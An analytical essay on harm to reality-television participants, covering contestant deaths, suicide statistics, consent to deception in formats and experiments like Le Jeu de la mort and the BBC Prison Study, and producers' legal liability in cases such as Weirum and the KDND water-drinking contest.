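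There is much less evidence about cause in these two deaths than in Dymond's. The MPs questioned ITV about *Love Island*'s contracts, casting and body image, but did not examine either contestant's time in the villa or how the editors had portrayed them. Both had left the programme well over a year before they died, so the immediate stress of filming is unlikely to explain their deaths by itself, and much else could have happened in their lives in that time.

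Fame, or the lack of it, can affect participants after filming ends. McCall told the committee that some contestants become famous while others are ignored, and that being ignored "can be as bad as being famous". In written evidence, ITV acknowledged that participants may face hateful comments online and that acquaintances may sell stories about them. Another former contestant, Malin Andersson, asked publicly whether it would take one more death before programmes provided proper aftercare. By then ITV had commissioned a medical review, and it extended its support for the 2019 series.

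Sudden fame and abuse could plausibly harm some *Love Island* contestants. It is unknown whether they contributed to either of these deaths, and the fact that both people had been on the programme is not enough to tell.

### Hana Kimura and *Terrace House*

In *Terrace House*, which the Japanese broadcaster Fuji TV made with Netflix, three men and three women share a home. Hana Kimura, a 22-year-old professional wrestler, joined the cast for the last season. In an episode released on 31 March 2020, she angrily confronted a housemate who had shrunk one of her wrestling costumes in the wash. Unseen Japan's *Behind Kimura Hana's Death, a Flailing TV Station* describes the new wave of harassment and death threats that followed. By then the coronavirus emergency had separated her from the rest of the cast. She died on 23 May.

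Her mother, Kyoko Kimura, alleged that staff had told cast members to do certain things. She also claimed that the crew kept filming while her daughter hyperventilated, and that the programme was edited to make her daughter look violent (The Japan Times, 2020). Fuji TV denied that anyone on the production side had instructed or forced the performers (Neo Tokyo 2099, *Broadcast Ethics and Program Improvement Organization (BPO) to determine if there was*, 2020). The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a producer may not think of a suggestion as an instruction, while a young performer who depends on the programme may feel that she has to follow it.

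Kyoko Kimura complained to Japan's Broadcasting Ethics & Program Improvement Organization (BPO), alleging a violation of human rights. In its March 2021 decision, the BPO committee instead found an "Ethical Problem" and criticised the production for showing too little regard for her daughter's mental health. The decision concerned the broadcaster's conduct and did not settle what caused the death.

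The audience's role is clearer here than in the other two cases, because the abuse was public and came only weeks before she died. But viewers were reacting to a quarrel that the producers had chosen to show. WrestleZone's *Hana Kimura's Mother Files A Human Rights Violation Complaint To BPO* reports that Fuji TV had also released YouTube videos about the dispute to build interest in the episode. The people who sent the threats are responsible for them, but the broadcaster helped direct their attention to her.

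### Counting the deaths

Neither individual cases nor the available count of suicides can settle whether the programmes caused harm. Whitlock found reports that 20 former reality television participants had died by suicide between 1994 and 2011. The figure is alarming, but calculating a suicide rate would also require knowing how many people took part and how long they lived afterwards.

Any conclusion depends on the number of participants, which is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that the suicide rate is 12 deaths per 100,000 people a year and that the count covers an average of five years for each participant. Among 10,000 participants, about six deaths would be expected, so 20 deaths would be more than three times the expected number. Among 100,000, about 60 would be expected, and 20 would be only a third of that. The count may also be wrong because it relies on reported deaths, and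 reporters are more likely to notice the death of a well-known contestant than that of someone who appeared once.

The calculation is easier for a single programme. McCall said that 30 to 40 people are selected for each series of *Love Island*, which suggests 120 to 160 over the four series before 2019. Among 150 people followed for three years each, an annual rate of 12 deaths per 100,000 would give 0.054 expected deaths, or about one death for every 18 casts of that size. Two deaths is about 37 times the expected number.

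The table uses the Poisson distribution, a standard way to calculate how often rare, independent events occur by chance. The rates are illustrative. A proper study would use official rates for each participant's age, sex and country.

| Deaths per 100,000 people a year | Expected deaths among 150 people over three years | Chance of two or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | about 1 in 700 |
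| 24 | 0.11 | about 1 in 180 |
| 60 | 0.27 | about 1 in 33 |

One chance in 700 would be strong evidence against the programme only if someone had picked *Love Island* before knowing about the deaths, but people ask about it because two contestants died. Suppose 500 programmes around the world have casts of this size and none of them does any harm. At the lowest rate in the table, there is still roughly an even chance that at least one of them will have two or more deaths. Journalists will write about that one, and a reader who then does the calculation will get the same 1 in 700. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to list the programmes before looking for deaths, or count only the deaths that happened after suspicion arose.

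The same reasoning applies to *The Jeremy Kyle Show*, which had many more participants. Among 20,000 guests, a rate of 12 per 100,000 gives 2.4 expected deaths in the year after filming, even if the programme was harmless. Many guests came with an addiction or a relationship in crisis, so the expected number was probably higher. For the first week, the same rate gives about 0.05 expected deaths. The timing of Dymond's death therefore makes it more suspicious than a later death would be, but it is also why his case drew so much attention.

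A better comparison would be with people who nearly took part. *Love Island* received about 98,000 applications and called back 90 to 100 people, so each series leaves some 50 to 70 who were called back but not cast. The match would be imperfect, because producers reject some of them on psychological grounds. Suicide is also too rare for a comparison of groups this small to detect even a doubling of the risk, so researchers would learn more by measuring depression, sleep and anxiety in both groups before filming and for a year or more afterwards. Whitlock found in 2012 that nobody had meaningfully measured the psychological effects, and that consulting psychologists were pressing for a year of follow-up.

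### Vulnerability, fame and abuse

The lower rows of the table assume that producers choose people who were already at greater risk. If the cast's underlying rate is five times as high, two deaths are unlikely rather than extraordinary. There is some evidence of such selection on *The Jeremy Kyle Show*. Its team posted appeals for guests on Facebook, and McCall told the committee in a letter, reported by The Press and Journal, that some of these asked for people who wanted lie-detector or DNA tests. Anyone who answers such an appeal probably has a serious dispute at home. *Love Island*'s psychological and medical checks should have the opposite effect, so its contestants might be healthier than other people their age.

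A former contestant's death may have little to do with television. Kerri-Anne Donaldson, a dancer who had appeared on *Britain's Got Talent*, died in 2023. Her inquest heard that a mental health unit had released her hours earlier, after staff wrongly played down her risk (Leigh Day, *Inquest into death of dancer who appeared on Britain's Got Talent concludes*, 2026). A count of deaths among reality television participants would probably include hers.

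A participant's earlier illness does not rule out the programme as a cause. Illness and public humiliation together may leave a person worse off than either would alone. Nor does earlier illness excuse the producers, since those who know a guest is fragile have more reason to foresee harm. *The Jeremy Kyle Show*'s screening was weak because it relied mainly on what applicants disclosed about themselves, supplemented by calls to friends and family. An MP remarked that this was odd for a programme built around testing whether people told the truth.

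The effects of fame and online abuse are also hard to separate from those of the programmes. ITV has an interest in blaming social media, because the alternative is to blame its formats, but its evidence here is believable. McCall said that clips on YouTube could create new problems for a guest who had come on the show to solve an old one. *The Jeremy Kyle Show* recorded up to 18 more shows a year than it needed, so some guests' episodes must never have aired. Comparing these guests with those whose episodes did air could help separate the audience's effect from that of filming. The comparison would need care, since the producers dropped some stories because they were worried about the people in them.

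### Participants who say that it helped

Many participants are glad they took part. Selby (2022), in *Participating in mental health interventions on television*, studied British series in which people receive therapy on screen, or join a choir or clear a cluttered home to improve their mental health. She interviewed 24 people, including former contributors, programme makers and therapists, and analysed how the contributors told the story of taking part.

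Contributors described their experience as a quest, a hard journey that changed them for the better. Some found a purpose in helping viewers with similar problems, and some moved from shame to pride by their own account. They cared about whether the therapy had worked, but also about whether they had told the story they wanted to tell and whether people had listened. The producers and therapists were strongly committed to contributors' welfare, but Selby found a basic tension between meeting contributors' needs and making an entertaining series. Some contributors had also lost control of their stories or received hostile comments online.

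These benefits should be taken seriously, but with some caution. Only some of the 24 were contributors, and people who have described their recovery on national television may be reluctant to say later that it did not last. The programmes were also designed to help, so they are a poor guide to what happens on a show designed to provoke a row. Even if most participants benefit, that does not make up for severe harm to a few.

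Selby's contributors valued a receptive audience, which Hana Kimura did not have. Two people who were equally candid on the same programme could judge it differently because viewers believed one and mocked the other, and neither could have known beforehand how viewers would respond.

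## Can people consent to a situation meant to surprise them?

To give informed consent, a person has to agree freely and understand what will happen and what the risks are. Many formats depend on surprise, so participants cannot have that understanding. If producers tell a contestant that her former boyfriend will walk in on Thursday, they lose the reaction they wanted to film, but unless they tell her, she cannot decide beforehand whether she wants him there.

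People can coherently agree to be surprised. A visitor to a haunted house doesn't know what is behind the next door, but she knows roughly what to expect, and she will be outside again in ten minutes. Suppose an actor takes her aside and tells her, falsely, that her son has had an accident. Her agreement to be frightened doesn't cover this, even though nobody promised her what form the fright would take.

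### Consent to a risk, an event or the footage

The haunted-house visitor has consented to a kind of risk. Her consent can cover an event she did not foresee, as long as it is roughly of the kind and severity she had in mind. To consent to a particular event, she has to know about it, as a patient knows which operation the surgeon will perform. This is rarely possible in formats built on surprise. The women on *FBoy Island* consented to a kind of risk, because they knew that some of the men would lie. The men whom *Surprise Wedding* misled about the programme consented to neither the kind of risk nor the particular event.

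Participants also have to consent to later use of the footage. The need for surprise is no reason to collect this consent in advance, because once the footage exists, the surprise is over and the participant can watch the recording before deciding. Many would still agree. The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of a famous obedience experiment for the American network ABC, and most of his subjects gave what they believed were electric shocks to another person. Nearly all of them then agreed to appear on the programme, and Burger told NPR that "they love being on television."

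But people's circumstances change. The contract for a Flemish parenting programme allowed the station to repeat the show for ever. The programme's executive producer told Mast that some families divorced after taking part, and that the station repeated their episodes a couple of years later, when they were going through hard times.

### Testing a typical contract

Consent carries much weight only if the person has information, understands it, is free from undue pressure, and has a real way out. The standard Flemish contract, which Mast studied in three versions, is a useful test case.

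The contract gave candidates little reliable information because the broadcaster could change the rules later. None of the clauses Mast quotes expressly permits lying to participants, but candidates gave up the right to object to "changes, abbreviations and/or additions" to their contributions. Former contestants are probably the best source of information about what a programme is like, but the ten-year confidentiality clause, which also covered the contract's terms, barred them from telling the next candidate what they had signed or how it had turned out.

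A candidate may also read every clause without understanding what it will mean for her. A participant in a historical reality series, who was about seventeen, told Mast that the producers should have warned the cast about online forums "where people would scorn us". The producers told them to ignore the comments only after the abuse had started. Ten minutes with a previous year's cast would have taught them more about this than any clause about publicity.

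Pressure is harder to judge from a document. Candidates had to accept the standard terms or stay at home, but most people lose little by staying at home. A parent who has run out of ideas for helping a violent child and sees a television expert as the last hope is less free to refuse. The pressure on participants is likely to be greater on set than when they sign, because by then they have told their employers, friends and families that they are taking part.

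The contract fails most clearly in its terms for withdrawal. Anyone who withdrew faced a fine, and the broadcaster's rights to a participant's name, life story and image were "final, irrevocable" and worldwide. The broadcaster could apparently still have used footage of a woman who paid the fine and went home. A court might not enforce such terms, but they can keep a participant from leaving as long as she believes they are binding.

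A producer could reply that the contract disclosed the uncertainty, and that an adult may accept an open-ended deal. One contestant on *Expedition Robinson* understood the deal, telling Mast that by signing "you're putting your life in their hands". The producer's argument is a reasonable defence of consent to a kind of risk. But the contract's only limit on rule changes was that they be "acceptable", and in practice the broadcaster decided what that meant.

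### The game of death

*Le Jeu de la mort* ("The Game of Death"), a French documentary broadcast in 2010, centred on an experiment testing how hard people find it to stop once they are on a television set. The experiment adapted the work of the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram, who reported in 1963 that most of his subjects would give a stranger apparently dangerous electric shocks when a researcher told them to. *The prescriptive power of the television host* (Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé, 2012) describes the adaptation, which replaced the researcher with a game-show host.

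The experimenters recruited 76 people from the Paris area, paid them 40 euros each, and told them they were testing a pilot for a new game, with no prize. A rigged draw always made the recruit the "questioner" and an actor the "contestant". In a real studio with an audience of about 100, the host had the actor strapped into a chair in a closed chamber, where the questioner could hear but not see him. The actor answered 24 of 27 questions wrong. For each wrong answer, the questioner had to pull a handle that supposedly delivered a shock, starting at 20 volts and rising to 460. Recorded grunts began at 80 volts and grew into screams and pleas to stop, then ceased after 420 volts.

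When a questioner hesitated, the host had up to five set responses, such as "Go on, we are taking all responsibility for this". If the questioner still refused after the fifth, the game ended. The team ran four versions.

| Version | Questioners who went to 460 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard: host present, pilot not for broadcast | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| A production assistant runs on at 120 volts and asks for the game to stop | 14 of 19 (74%) |
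| Questioners expect the pilot to be broadcast | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Host leaves the set at 80 volts | 2 of 7 (about 28%) |

Beauvois and colleagues concluded that the host's physical presence was decisive, because most people stopped when she left, even though the lights, cameras and audience stayed. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The team added that version late and ran it on the people who remained, so it had only seven subjects, and they were not randomly assigned. The audience seemed to matter less than one might expect. When a questioner had resisted the host four times, she asked what the audience thought, and the crowd urged the questioner on. Only one of the 16 people who heard this went on to the end, but their earlier resistance meant they were the hardest people to persuade.

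The finding matters for consent because these people had agreed beforehand to give the shocks. A supposed producer explained the game and asked if they still wanted to take part. The 2012 paper reports that nobody refused, but the same team's earlier account, *Une transposition du paradigme d'obéissance de Milgram à la télévision* (Courbet, Oberlé and Beauvois, 2011), mentions one refusal, over money. Many then showed signs of strain. At 80 volts, 70% of them laughed openly, which the team took as a release of tension, and 17% tried to give away the right answer by their tone of voice. Most carried on anyway, with no prize to win, so staying on a set is poor evidence that someone still wants to be there.

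Participants were asked afterwards to divide 100 points of responsibility among everyone involved. Those who had gone to the end gave the producer about 43 points and themselves 25, while those who had stopped gave the producer 31 and themselves 40. Those who went to the end may just have been excusing themselves, but they may also have felt that continuing was not really their decision.

### Objections to the experiment

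The documentary's makers presented the 81% obedience rate as proof that people obey a television host more than a scientist, and more than they did 50 years ago. Begue (2011), in *Milgram revient en France*, calls the comparison pure fantasy. Milgram's rate in the most similar version was lower, at 62.5%, but the French experiment had no version with a scientist, and several earlier laboratory studies had found rates of 85% or more. The 2012 paper reported no statistically significant difference from Milgram's result.

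Some critics doubt that the questioners believed in the shocks. Le Grignou and Neveu (2012), in *Le Jeu de la mort, suite et fin*, argue that people recruited by a company to test a game, on a gaudy set with a chanting crowd, have good grounds for treating it as a game. They may half believe in the danger, or act without deciding whether they believe in it. The journalist Robert Mackey, cited in The Week's *Human nature*, similarly suggested that contestants may have guessed, correctly, that producers would never ask for something so immoral. If so, the experiment shows less about cruelty than its makers thought. But this explanation offers little reassurance about consent, because participants in real programmes also trust that somebody responsible has checked that everything is all right.

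According to Catholic Exchange, citing AFP, the psychologist Jacques Sémelin objected that the experiment was manipulative from the start because participants had signed a contract obliging them to follow the host's instructions. One contestant said she obeyed because "I was afraid to spoil the program." Sémelin saw the contract and this fear as flaws because they make it harder to isolate pure obedience. But real programmes have the same features, which makes the experiment a better guide to television.

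Le Grignou and Neveu also suspect that the volunteers were unusual. The recruiters emailed 13,000 people and about 2,600 replied, which Courbet and colleagues say is normal for such an appeal. Reality television also relies on volunteers, so this objection matters little here. A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured willingness to hurt someone else, which does not establish that people will also put up with harm to themselves, although a fear of spoiling the programme could lead them to do both.

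Begue also found that personality affected how far the questioners went. The least conscientious third gave shocks of up to 363 volts on average, while the most conscientious third averaged 460, the maximum. Agreeable people also went further, and he thinks this was probably to avoid an unpleasant conflict with the host. A way out that requires contradicting the person in charge may therefore work worst for polite and dutiful participants.

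### The BBC Prison Study

In December 2001 the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam put 15 men in a mock prison at a film studio near London, and the BBC filmed them for a documentary series. The study re-examined the Stanford prison experiment, in which Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners. Zimbardo stopped his study after six days of a planned two weeks, as guards became brutal and prisoners broke down.

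The new study turned out differently. Reicher and Haslam (2006) report in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* that the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners eventually overcame them. The men then set up a commune of equals, and when it began to fail, some of them wanted to impose a much harsher regime.

The consent form illustrates agreement to a kind of risk. It warned of physical and psychological discomfort, confinement, constant surveillance and stress, but the men did not know what the experimenters had planned. On the third day the guards promoted one prisoner to join them, and the experimenters then announced that there would be no more promotions. Later they brought in a new prisoner with trade union experience, expecting him to encourage collective action. They also deceived the guards by saying that assessments had shown they were reliable and trustworthy,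 when the roles of guard and prisoner had been assigned at random.

The prisoners did know what would not happen to them. A list of rights posted in the cells ruled out violence, sleep deprivation, strip searches, and abuse based on race, religion or sexuality, and it included the right to withdraw at any time. A list like this is the most useful idea in the study for television, because it limits the possible surprises without revealing any of them.

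An independent panel of five, chaired by an MP, oversaw the men's welfare. McDermott (2019), the psychologist who proposed it, recalls that the researchers had not clearly separated their roles as investigators and as managers of the prison. According to the panel's report, *BBC Television 'The Experiment'* (McDermott, Öpik and colleagues, 2002), any three members could end the study or remove a participant, and the BBC had agreed to this by contract. Members visited unannounced every day. Before filming they had themselves locked in a cell, and they vetted the punishments that guards could use. Two clinical psychologists also watched from early morning until late evening and could demand that a participant leave.

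The study could have lasted ten days but ended after eight. McDermott and colleagues state that the panel never used its formal powers or considered closing the study. By 13 December the experimenters had finished their planned interventions, but the men wanted to stay and try to run their commune, and the panel did not object.

When a guard's grandmother died overseas, the experimenters told him, offered him the chance to leave, and arranged a private session with a psychologist. He chose to stay. This was ongoing consent, which means checking a participant's agreement again when circumstances change. Two other guards left after the prison system collapsed, so participants evidently could leave.

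The panel was less independent than its name suggests. The BBC chose its members, one of whom was a BBC employee, and paid the other four a nominal fee. The panel did criticise the first cut of the programmes, including the unflattering depiction of some prisoners, and asked to see a revised version. But participants lacked a good complaints procedure. One man's concerns about psychological aftercare reached the panel only because he had emailed Zimbardo, the designer of the Stanford experiment, who passed them on.

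### What television could borrow from research

Psychologists faced the conflict between consent and surprise long before reality television producers did, because people behave differently when they know what an experiment is testing. Courbet and colleagues cite a review that found deception in 59% of the studies it covered, which were published between 1969 and 1979. Researchers responded with safeguards, most of which would not spoil a surprise on television.

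One safeguard is review by outsiders before anything starts. The University of Exeter's ethics committee examined the prison study for six months and required amendments before approving it. Reviewers can know every twist in a format without revealing any to the participants. The review would take producers some time, and they might have to drop some twists.

Limits on deception would restrict producers more. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive people only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method would work. Researchers may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Producers would struggle to show comparable value, but they could adopt the ban on deception that leads to severe distress. This rule would allow a hidden saboteur in a game, but probably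 wouldn't allow a producer to falsely tell a contestant that the man she loves is about to propose.

Researchers must also let people withdraw without penalty. Letting people leave doesn't reveal the surprise, although departures can ruin a series. Under the same rule, a production could prepare by casting reserves and paying people for the days they have completed, but it could not fine them for leaving. *Le Jeu de la mort* was a poor model here, since its questioners might have to refuse five times before the host let them stop.

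After deceiving someone, researchers debrief them by explaining the deception and its purpose and dealing with any distress. The French team did this thoroughly. As soon as a questioner came off the set, the team revealed the trick, introduced the unharmed actor, and then talked with the questioner for one to two hours. The team telephoned everyone within three days and offered therapy on request. It gave people about ten months to withdraw from the documentary, and invited them to a private screening with family and friends a month before broadcast. Four people had declined to sign over the use of their image, and one more withdrew after the screening.

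Five weeks after filming, 64 of the 76 returned a questionnaire, and 89% of the questioners said they would take part in another experiment. The 12 who did not reply may have felt differently. Courbet and colleagues acknowledge that they duped their subjects and caused most of them considerable distress. They also acknowledge that proving that the distress was temporary does not settle the ethical question.

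The deception continued after the debriefing. To study the questioners' personalities, Begue's team contacted nearly 90% of them again that winter and asked them to complete what it called an opinion poll. The questioners, who had learned in April that researchers had tricked them, did not connect the poll with the game show and did not know they were research subjects again.

Television could debrief participants afterward, as researchers do, because the surprise is over by then, though a series that airs while filming continues would have to do it quickly. Letting people withdraw their footage would also leave the surprise intact, but it threatens the producer's investment and editorial control, which are real interests. The only part of research consent that would destroy the surprise is a full description beforehand of what will happen.

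### Agreeing in advance to be deceived

A producer who cannot describe a deception in advance could still ask participants to agree that the production may mislead them, without saying how or when. This is more than people get in covert online experiments, and American federal research rules provide a precedent. The rules exempt some harmless behavioural studies from certain requirements, even if researchers deceive people about a study's purpose, provided those people agree beforehand to be misled. But the study must also be brief and painless, with no likely lasting harm, and the researcher must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. A dating show could easily copy the agreement, but it would rarely meet the other conditions.

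The case for allowing such agreements is that some people enjoy being fooled and are entitled to say so. In *Screen Lives*, her doctoral thesis on documentary contributors, Coleman (2023) complains that commentators persistently treat contributors as victims and dupes, and that few researchers have asked them what they get out of taking part. Rejecting an adult's considered wish to be surprised would also treat her as a dupe.

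The strongest objection to this kind of consent is that nobody can weigh a risk without knowing what it is. Suppose a programme plans to reunite contestants with estranged parents. Most would find this awkward and some would be delighted, but for one woman, whose father was violent, it would be terrible. She has the most need to refuse, but a consent form that mentions only "unexpected events" gives her no reason to. She signs because she assumes the producers would not do anything dreadful, and they don't know enough about her to realise that the reunion would be dreadful for her.

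Producers can answer part of this objection by asking for consent in stages. Before filming, they would describe the kinds of surprise involved, promise that certain things would not happen, and let each participant add her own exclusions. The woman could rule out contact with her father without learning that anyone had planned it. After revealing a deception, the producers would ask her whether she wanted to continue. Mast regards disclosure at this point as indispensable and thinks renegotiating consent makes the deception less objectionable. Before broadcast, the woman would watch the footage and decide again whether to continue.

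Staged consent has its own weakness because people find it hard to go back on earlier choices. The French questioners agreed to continue after hearing the rules, sat through make-up, and then told the host that everything was fine. Beauvois and colleagues note that, in theory, each free choice makes the next step in the same direction more likely. They reject this as the explanation for their own results, because most people stopped when the host left. But the same effect could still lead participants to say yes each morning when a producer asks whether they are happy to go on. Their answers would mean more if someone outside the production asked them away from the set, with a car ready for anyone who wanted to leave.

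Later consent also cannot undo what has happened. A man who discovers on Friday that his closest friend in the house was an actor can go home and refuse to let his footage be used, but he has still spent the week confiding in someone who was paid to listen. The more harm a surprise could do, the less it helps to ask for consent afterwards, so producers have to rule out more before they begin.

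## When are producers liable in court?

An injured participant can sue for compensation when producers fail to rule out serious harm. She is most likely to win if the producers created a danger they could foresee and she was physically hurt. Claims for psychological harm are harder to win. Many disputes end in settlement or private arbitration and never reach a judgment, so the useful American cases are few and rather unusual. Two of them concern radio contests.

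### The steps of a negligence claim

A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, the four elements that the Michigan appeal judge William Murphy lists in *Patricia Graves v Warner Bros* (2002). If a production kept a contestant awake for two nights to make her irritable, and she developed severe depression, she would have to prove all four to win her case.

A participant who sues has to show that the production owed her a duty of care. A judge normally decides this, based on factors such as whether the harm was foreseeable, how close the relationship was, and what burden a duty would place on defendants. To prove breach, she has to show that the production did something a reasonably careful producer would not have done. Depriving her of sleep for entertainment would probably count, but letting one party run late might not.

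To prove causation, a participant who sues over lack of sleep has to show that it probably made her ill. This is difficult if she had been depressed before or lost her job the same month. The court also asks whether the link is close enough, so that a producer does not pay for everything that later goes wrong in her life. Inquests do not decide civil liability, but on the evidence the coroner heard about Steve Dymond's death, a negligence claim over *The Jeremy Kyle Show* would probably have failed at this step.

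A claimant must also have suffered damage that the law compensates. In English negligence law, distress and humiliation alone are not enough, and a claimant with no physical injury needs a recognised psychiatric illness. This excludes much of what participants complain about. The courts also limit who can claim for such an illness. People whom the defendant put in physical danger usually can, even if they escaped unhurt, while those who saw someone else injured generally need a close tie to the victim and must have been near the event. A contestant who falls ill after a week of insults fits neither category.

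Cases about stress at work are a better comparison. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that an employer can usually assume its staff will withstand the normal pressures of the job, unless it knows of a particular vulnerability. Producers have less excuse than most employers, because they design the pressure and may have a psychologist's report on each participant. But the court also thought that an employer offering confidential counselling was unlikely to be in breach. Later courts have not treated counselling as a guaranteed defence, though a production with a welfare team would rely on *Hatton*.

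Many American states also restrict claims for emotional harm caused by carelessness, though the rules vary. A claimant can instead allege that the defendant caused the distress deliberately or recklessly, but must then prove that the conduct was extreme and outrageous.

### Creating a danger or failing to prevent one

American courts distinguish between creating a danger (misfeasance) and failing to protect someone from it (nonfeasance). A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning usually has no legal duty to help, but he is liable if he knocked the stranger in. A claim for nonfeasance normally requires a special relationship between the claimant and the defendant, such as guest and innkeeper or employee and employer. These relationships create a duty because a person who has put her safety under someone else's control is less able to protect herself.

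In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (Mosk, 1975), a unanimous California Supreme Court applied this distinction to a radio contest. In July 1970 the Los Angeles station KHJ, which had 48% of the area's teenage audience, sent a disc jockey around the city in a conspicuous red car and announced where he was heading. The first listener to find him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won a small cash prize.

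Two teenagers who had arrived too late at one stop followed the disc jockey towards the next at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. The younger teenager stopped only to report the crash to a police officer, then caught up with the disc jockey and won some money. A jury awarded the dead man's wife and children $300,000 against the station and the other teenager.

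KHJ argued that it could assume listeners would drive carefully, that nobody had been hurt before, and that it had no duty to control other people. The court rejected all three arguments. Reckless driving by excited teenagers was the danger the contest created, and the disc jockey had noticed cars following him before. If a defendant could escape liability because no accident had happened yet, the first victim could never recover damages. The family did not need to prove a special relationship because the station had created the risk.

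The station also warned that shops would become liable for customers who hurried to a sale. Mosk replied that haste at a sale is an incidental result of scarcity, whereas KHJ had set out to create a race on public roads. It could have entertained its listeners with a safer format. This reasoning treats planned stress more severely than accidental stress, and it would also apply to a television producer who could have made a milder programme.

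### The murder after *The Jenny Jones Show*

In March 1995 the American talk show *The Jenny Jones Show* invited Jonathan Schmitz to meet a secret admirer, who turned out to be another man, Scott Amedure. Three days after the recording, Schmitz found a suggestive note on his door from Amedure and shot him dead. The show never broadcast the segment. Amedure's family sued the show, its owner and its producer for ambushing Schmitz, and a jury awarded them $29.3 million.

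The Michigan Court of Appeals overturned the award by two votes to one. In *Graves v Warner Bros*, Griffin (2002) wrote for the majority that any special relationship had ended when the two men left the studio peacefully. The killing took place three days later and hundreds of miles away. Griffin accepted that a defendant who creates a danger can be liable for another person's crime, but only if the crime was foreseeable. People can normally assume that others will obey the criminal law, and Schmitz had seemed a well-adjusted adult who had agreed to be surprised by someone whose sex he did not know.

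Murphy dissented. Schmitz had told the show that he did not want the admirer to be a man, and the jury had heard testimony that the defendants had been warned before the recording about the dangers of such programmes. Schmitz also had a history of mental illness, suicide attempts and trouble controlling his anger. There was no evidence that the producers knew this, but Murphy would have treated them as if they did. He argued that producers who wanted to ambush people for their own benefit had to take their guests as they were.

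Murphy based this on the "eggshell skull" rule, under which someone who carelessly injures an unusually fragile person has to pay for all the harm, even if a stronger person would have been hurt less. He is right that the family were complaining about something the producers did, and his rule would give producers an excellent reason to screen guests. But the eggshell rule normally determines how much a careless defendant pays, and he stretched it to decide whether violence by someone else was foreseeable. Even a producer who knew Schmitz's whole history might have thought a breakdown or a fight more likely than a murder.

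The Supreme Court of Michigan left the majority's ruling in place, and in *Graves v. Warner Bros* (2003) it refused to reconsider, with two judges disagreeing. The ruling did not decide what producers owe to the person they ambush. The claim was for the death of Amedure, who knew about the surprise, and Schmitz was not suing over his own humiliation.

### The water-drinking contest

Jennifer Strange, a 28-year-old mother of three, died in January 2007 after a contest at KDND, a radio station in Sacramento, California. Contestants drank water at regular intervals, and whoever went longest without urinating or vomiting won a games console. *Entercom License, LLC, Applications for Renewal of License for Station KDND(FM)* (2016), a notice from the FCC, the American broadcasting regulator, summarises the evidence from the trial and the broadcasts.

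The station had announced that contestants would drink a glass of eight or 16 ounces every 15 minutes. When they arrived, staff told them it would be eight ounces every ten minutes. After about an hour and a half, the hosts switched to 16.9-ounce bottles every ten minutes, apparently because they worried that the show would end before the contest did. The new rate was about three litres an hour, roughly three times that of eight ounces every 15 minutes. A medical expert testified that the changes had increased the risk of death.

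Staff knew about the danger. They had joked on air about a student who died from drinking too much water, and during the contest several listeners, some of them medical professionals, called to warn them. The staff replied that the contestants had signed releases. No medical personnel were present. An expert testified that treatment could have saved Strange at any point before she had a convulsion or lost consciousness.

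The radio station's owner argued that the death was unforeseeable and that Strange herself had been careless, according to ABA Journal's *Jury Says Radio Station Must Pay $16.6M in Woman's Water Intoxication Death*. The jury ordered Entercom Sacramento, the local company, to pay her family $16.6 million because its disc jockeys and managers had been negligent in the course of their work. Rex Perschbacher, a law professor quoted in UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Perschbacher Comments on Wrongful Death Judgment for KCRA-3*, thought the jury was signalling that organisers who "knew better" must take extra care of the people they attract.

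The jury did not find the parent company negligent. In a statement published by Deane Media Solutions, its chief executive later blamed "unauthorized and appalling actions" by employees who had broken company procedures. The local company was still liable, because an employer usually has to pay for negligence by staff doing their jobs, even when they break its rules.

*16 Million Dollar Verdict in Strange Wrongful Death Case* (Wilson, 2016) quotes trade reports that an insurer would pay the full amount and that there would be no appeal. The verdict is therefore a warning to the industry but not binding precedent. The FCC later noted that the company also surrendered the station's licence rather than fight over renewal.

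### Why the outcomes differ

The contests led directly and predictably to injury. KHJ wanted listeners to race, and they did. KDND told Strange to drink water, which killed her without a third party's intervening act. *The Jenny Jones Show* wanted an embarrassing surprise, but Amedure died because Schmitz chose to commit a crime days later. KDND was also explicitly warned that its contest could kill, sometimes while it could still have stopped the contest.

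The courts also treated the juries differently. Mosk regarded foreseeability as a question for the jury and asked only whether substantial evidence supported its finding. Griffin thought no reasonable jury could have found the murder foreseeable. Murphy would have accepted the verdict, so a different panel might have let Amedure's family keep their award.

Much of the harm in reality television falls between these cases. Producers who seat two quarrelling couples together would struggle to claim that the shouting was unforeseeable, but they could more plausibly make that claim about a depressive illness that appears a year later, after abuse from viewers.

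Alcohol can strengthen a claim against producers. The Australian Lawyers Alliance article on *Married at First Sight* describes allegations by a participant who had left the Australian series and returned for a dinner party. She said that producers kept her in a car for almost four hours and told her what the others had been saying about her. She also said that she was given two bottles of champagne in the car and drank both. If a court accepted this account, the producers would find it hard to argue that they played no part in the row that followed. The other diners might also have a claim, but they would have to prove an injury.

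### What a waiver is worth

A waiver is a contract term in which a participant gives up the right to sue for some kinds of harm. In Britain, it gives a producer little protection against a serious negligence claim. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from using a contract or notice to exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and defines personal injury to include impairment of mental condition. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a similar ban for consumer contracts.

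A British producer can still use a form to warn participants of the risks, and a clear warning may help show that it took care. A participant who ignores the warning may receive less compensation if the court decides she was partly to blame. But signing the form does not by itself prove that she accepted the risk of the producer's carelessness.

Whether American courts enforce liability waivers depends on the state. Virginia and Louisiana do not enforce advance waivers of liability for physical injury caused by negligence. California courts often enforce clearly worded waivers for ordinary negligence in recreational activities, but not for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or deliberate harm.

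KDND's release did not meet even the more permissive Californian standard. Wilson, a media activist who attended the trial and strongly supported the family, writes that the judge told jurors the generic form was too vague to be a valid waiver. The station had also drafted rules warning that participation might be hazardous, but never gave them to the contestants. Staff had reassured worried callers by mentioning the releases, which did not protect the station.

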